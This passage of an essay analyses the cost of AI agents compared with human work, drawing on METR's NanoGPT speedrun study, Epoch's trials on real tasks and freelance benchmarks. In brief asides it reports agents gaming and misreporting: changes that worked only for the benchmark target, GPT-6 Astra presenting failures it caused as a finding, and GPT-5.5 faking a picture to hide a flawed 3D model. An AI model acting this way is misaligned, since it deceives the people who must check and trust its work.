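To draw the human curve, METR needed the cost of a further 1% speed-up. It interviewed two of the most prolific contestants, who had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six records. Together those records sped up training by 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. These estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. This gave 16 hours, or $2,400 at a wage of $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

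The two estimates agree partly because METR used the interviews to correct the model's figures. Both probably leave out a lot of work. According to METR's interview notes, one contestant spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the two contestants reported for an average record. Some records also relied on published research, and METR didn't count the researchers' hours.

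The human cost also depends on the stage of the contest. Up to about record 19, contestants mostly imported known techniques, and each 1% cost only about $200. Since then the cost has been fairly stable, so METR could treat the human curve as a straight line.

#### What the agents achieved

METR ran six models on the training code from March 2026, when the record was 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend about $10,000 over five days. METR then reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

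The extra runs mattered because training times vary by chance. An agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to make progress even if none of the changes help. The apparent gains of the two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran the code, so their expenditure horizons were about $0. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Without the reruns, METR would have underestimated the improvement between generations.

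The two best models made small but real improvements. The table shows their expenditure horizons under three assumptions about what people need to spend for a 1% speed-up:

| | Verified speed-up | $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

If human work costs four times as much as METR assumed, the expenditure horizons are also about four times as long, because the agents' curves are nearly flat at that point. If human work costs $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon shrinks 27-fold and falls slightly below GPT-5.5's. A cost ratio is less sensitive, since the same error in the human cost would change it by a factor of 2.5 for both models. Anyone fitting a doubling time to expenditure horizons would have to check that the trend holds under different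 assumptions about the human cost.

The contest's maintainer would accept only some of this work. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the software that loads the training data, which is a common kind of contribution from people. He would reject changes that worked only for this target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish. METR estimates that the acceptable changes account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 per 1%, that work is worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

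METR discarded earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, because the models had been exposed to information about later records. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR asked the models about records set after the new starting point, March 2026, their answers contained no information about them.

The results are already somewhat dated. The Decoder notes that METR tested neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than its predecessor. Wasting less effort could lengthen the expenditure horizon, though the maintainer's verdict suggests that more original ideas would help too.

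### When experiments cost more than inference

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most NanoGPT runs. In a run that cost $3,300, inference would therefore account for about $330 to $990, and halving token prices would cut the total cost by 5% to 15%.

This limits what T_c can show about AI research. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000, of which $200 is inference and $800 is experiments. If the inference cost falls by 75% in a year and the experiments still cost the same, the total falls by only 15%, to $850. The inference cost has halved twice, but at this rate the customer's bill would take more than four years to halve. If newer agents run more experiments, the bill can even grow quickly while inference gets cheaper.

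People spent much less on experiments. One contestant spent about $3,000 on computing for all 18 of his records, or roughly $170 each. The average record took about $3,600 of labour, so computing was less than 5% of the total. METR left computing out of the human cost. One contestant told METR that progress was limited by ideas rather than compute.

Part of the difference comes from METR's setup. The agents had continuous access to far more chips than the contestants usually used, and METR thinks they ran many wasteful experiments. It expects that a better scaffold would reduce the cost but hardly change the expenditure horizon. If an agent quickly reaches a 1.5% speed-up and then stops improving, its expenditure horizon is what a person would charge for 1.5%, about $3,750, whether the agent needs $300 or $3,000 to get there. An agent could therefore become ten times cheaper, raising the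 customer's saving from about $750 to about $3,450, without changing its expenditure horizon.

### The wage and the hours

METR chose $150 an hour, somewhat more than Ord's $120, to match a salary of $300,000 a year for a junior AI researcher.

Who does the task can matter more than their hourly wage, because maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on METR's own code. Suppose a contractor charging $100 an hour takes eight hours to do a task that an agent attempts for $160. The ratio of agent cost to human cost is 20%. An expert who charges $200 an hour but works five times as fast would cost $320, which raises the ratio to 50%. If the expert is 18 times as fast, the bill is about $89 and the agent costs almost twice as much as the expert.

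The NanoGPT study largely avoids this problem because its contestants already knew the code well. One contestant had spent about 70 hours on his first record, most of it learning how the training code and the contest worked.

Time spent learning a project can also distort T_h. If a contractor needs two hours to understand any project, a task that takes an expert half an hour takes the contractor 2.5 hours, and one that takes an expert 20 hours takes the contractor 22. If the horizon grows from the first task to the second, it grows 40-fold in expert time but only about 9-fold in contractor time. T_h measured in contractor time would therefore be too long, and hourly cost would seem to fall too slowly or rise too fast. If longer projects need proportionally more learning, the trend isn't affected.

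Human completion times are also getting harder to collect. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One said he left out issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Tasks where AI helps most are therefore likely to be missing from comparisons with unaided people.

An hour of an agent's running time is different from an hour of human work. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in an October report that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents using frontier models (summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, because each would run 168 hours a week, while an employee works about 40.

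These figures compare time rather than output. An agent's cost per human-hour of work depends on how much human work it gets through in an hour. If an agent costs $20 an hour to run and attempts four human-hours of work in that time, it costs $5 per human-hour attempted. At a 50% success rate, each completed human-hour costs $10. The cost also depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5 but 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an agent-hour with Fable 5 uses roughly 30 to 60 times as much of the chips' capacity.

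### Checking and repairing the work

An employer also has to pay someone to check whether the agent succeeded. GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, includes this in its measures of speed and cost. According to METR, these measures combine how often a model's work beats a professional's with the time and cost of running the model, having an expert review the result, and redoing the work if necessary.

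A simple version shows how these costs interact. Let w be what a person charges for the task, c the cost of the agent's attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the probability that it is good enough. If a person redoes every failure from the beginning, the average cost is

c + v + (1 − p) · w

The agent saves money only if the cost of an attempt plus the cost of checking it (c + v) is less than the agent's success rate times the cost of doing the task by hand (p · w). Suppose a task costs $800 by hand, and an agent attempts it for $40 and succeeds half the time. If each check costs $100 and a person redoes the failed attempts, the average cost is $540, a saving of about a third. If the check costs $400 instead, the average is $840, and the employer would save nothing even if the agent were free.

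Checking and rework therefore set a minimum for the full cost of using an agent. At the 50% horizon, if checking takes a tenth of the time the task takes a person, the full cost can't fall below 60% of the human cost, however long T_c is compared with T_h. Lower inference costs bring the full cost closer to that minimum, but lowering the minimum itself requires more reliable agents, cheaper checks or failures that are easier to repair.

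#### Trials on real work

Some failed work is worth repairing. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

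If repairing the agent's work takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the $800 task again costs $540 on average, even if the agent never gets it completely right. But a score of 65% may leave more than 35% of the work, because Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A reviewer would have to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment, which could take longer than doing it properly from the start.

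Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a further trial in November, none of six models, including two newer ones, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Freelance prices give a rough limit on what an employer can spend on running an agent and checking its work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share completed at professional quality rose from 2.5% for the best agent at launch to 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. If the success rate is the same for cheap and expensive projects and failed work is worthless, running the agent and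 checking its work must cost less than $15 per attempted project at the lower rate and about $97 at the higher one. The higher success rate raises this limit even if inference cost stays the same.

Automatic checking can't yet reliably reduce the cost. AI judges rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model. To catch this, a reviewer had to inspect the 3D model in the right software.

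#### People who work with agents

Many researchers and developers now use agents throughout their work, so the choice is often between a person with one model and a person with another. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

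At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 is the better choice for this task if it adds less than that to the cost of inference and experiments. METR compared two models, so it didn't need anyone to work without AI, but it also couldn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. METR's earlier research found that people can do worse with AI than without it.

In some jobs, agents already cost more than the person using them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 90th-percentile figure of $23,000. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. The median researcher's agents would therefore have to do 16 hours of useful human work a day to justify their list price, and those at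 the 90th percentile about 153 hours. The actual thresholds are probably lower, because OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models and its researchers may earn more than $150 an hour.
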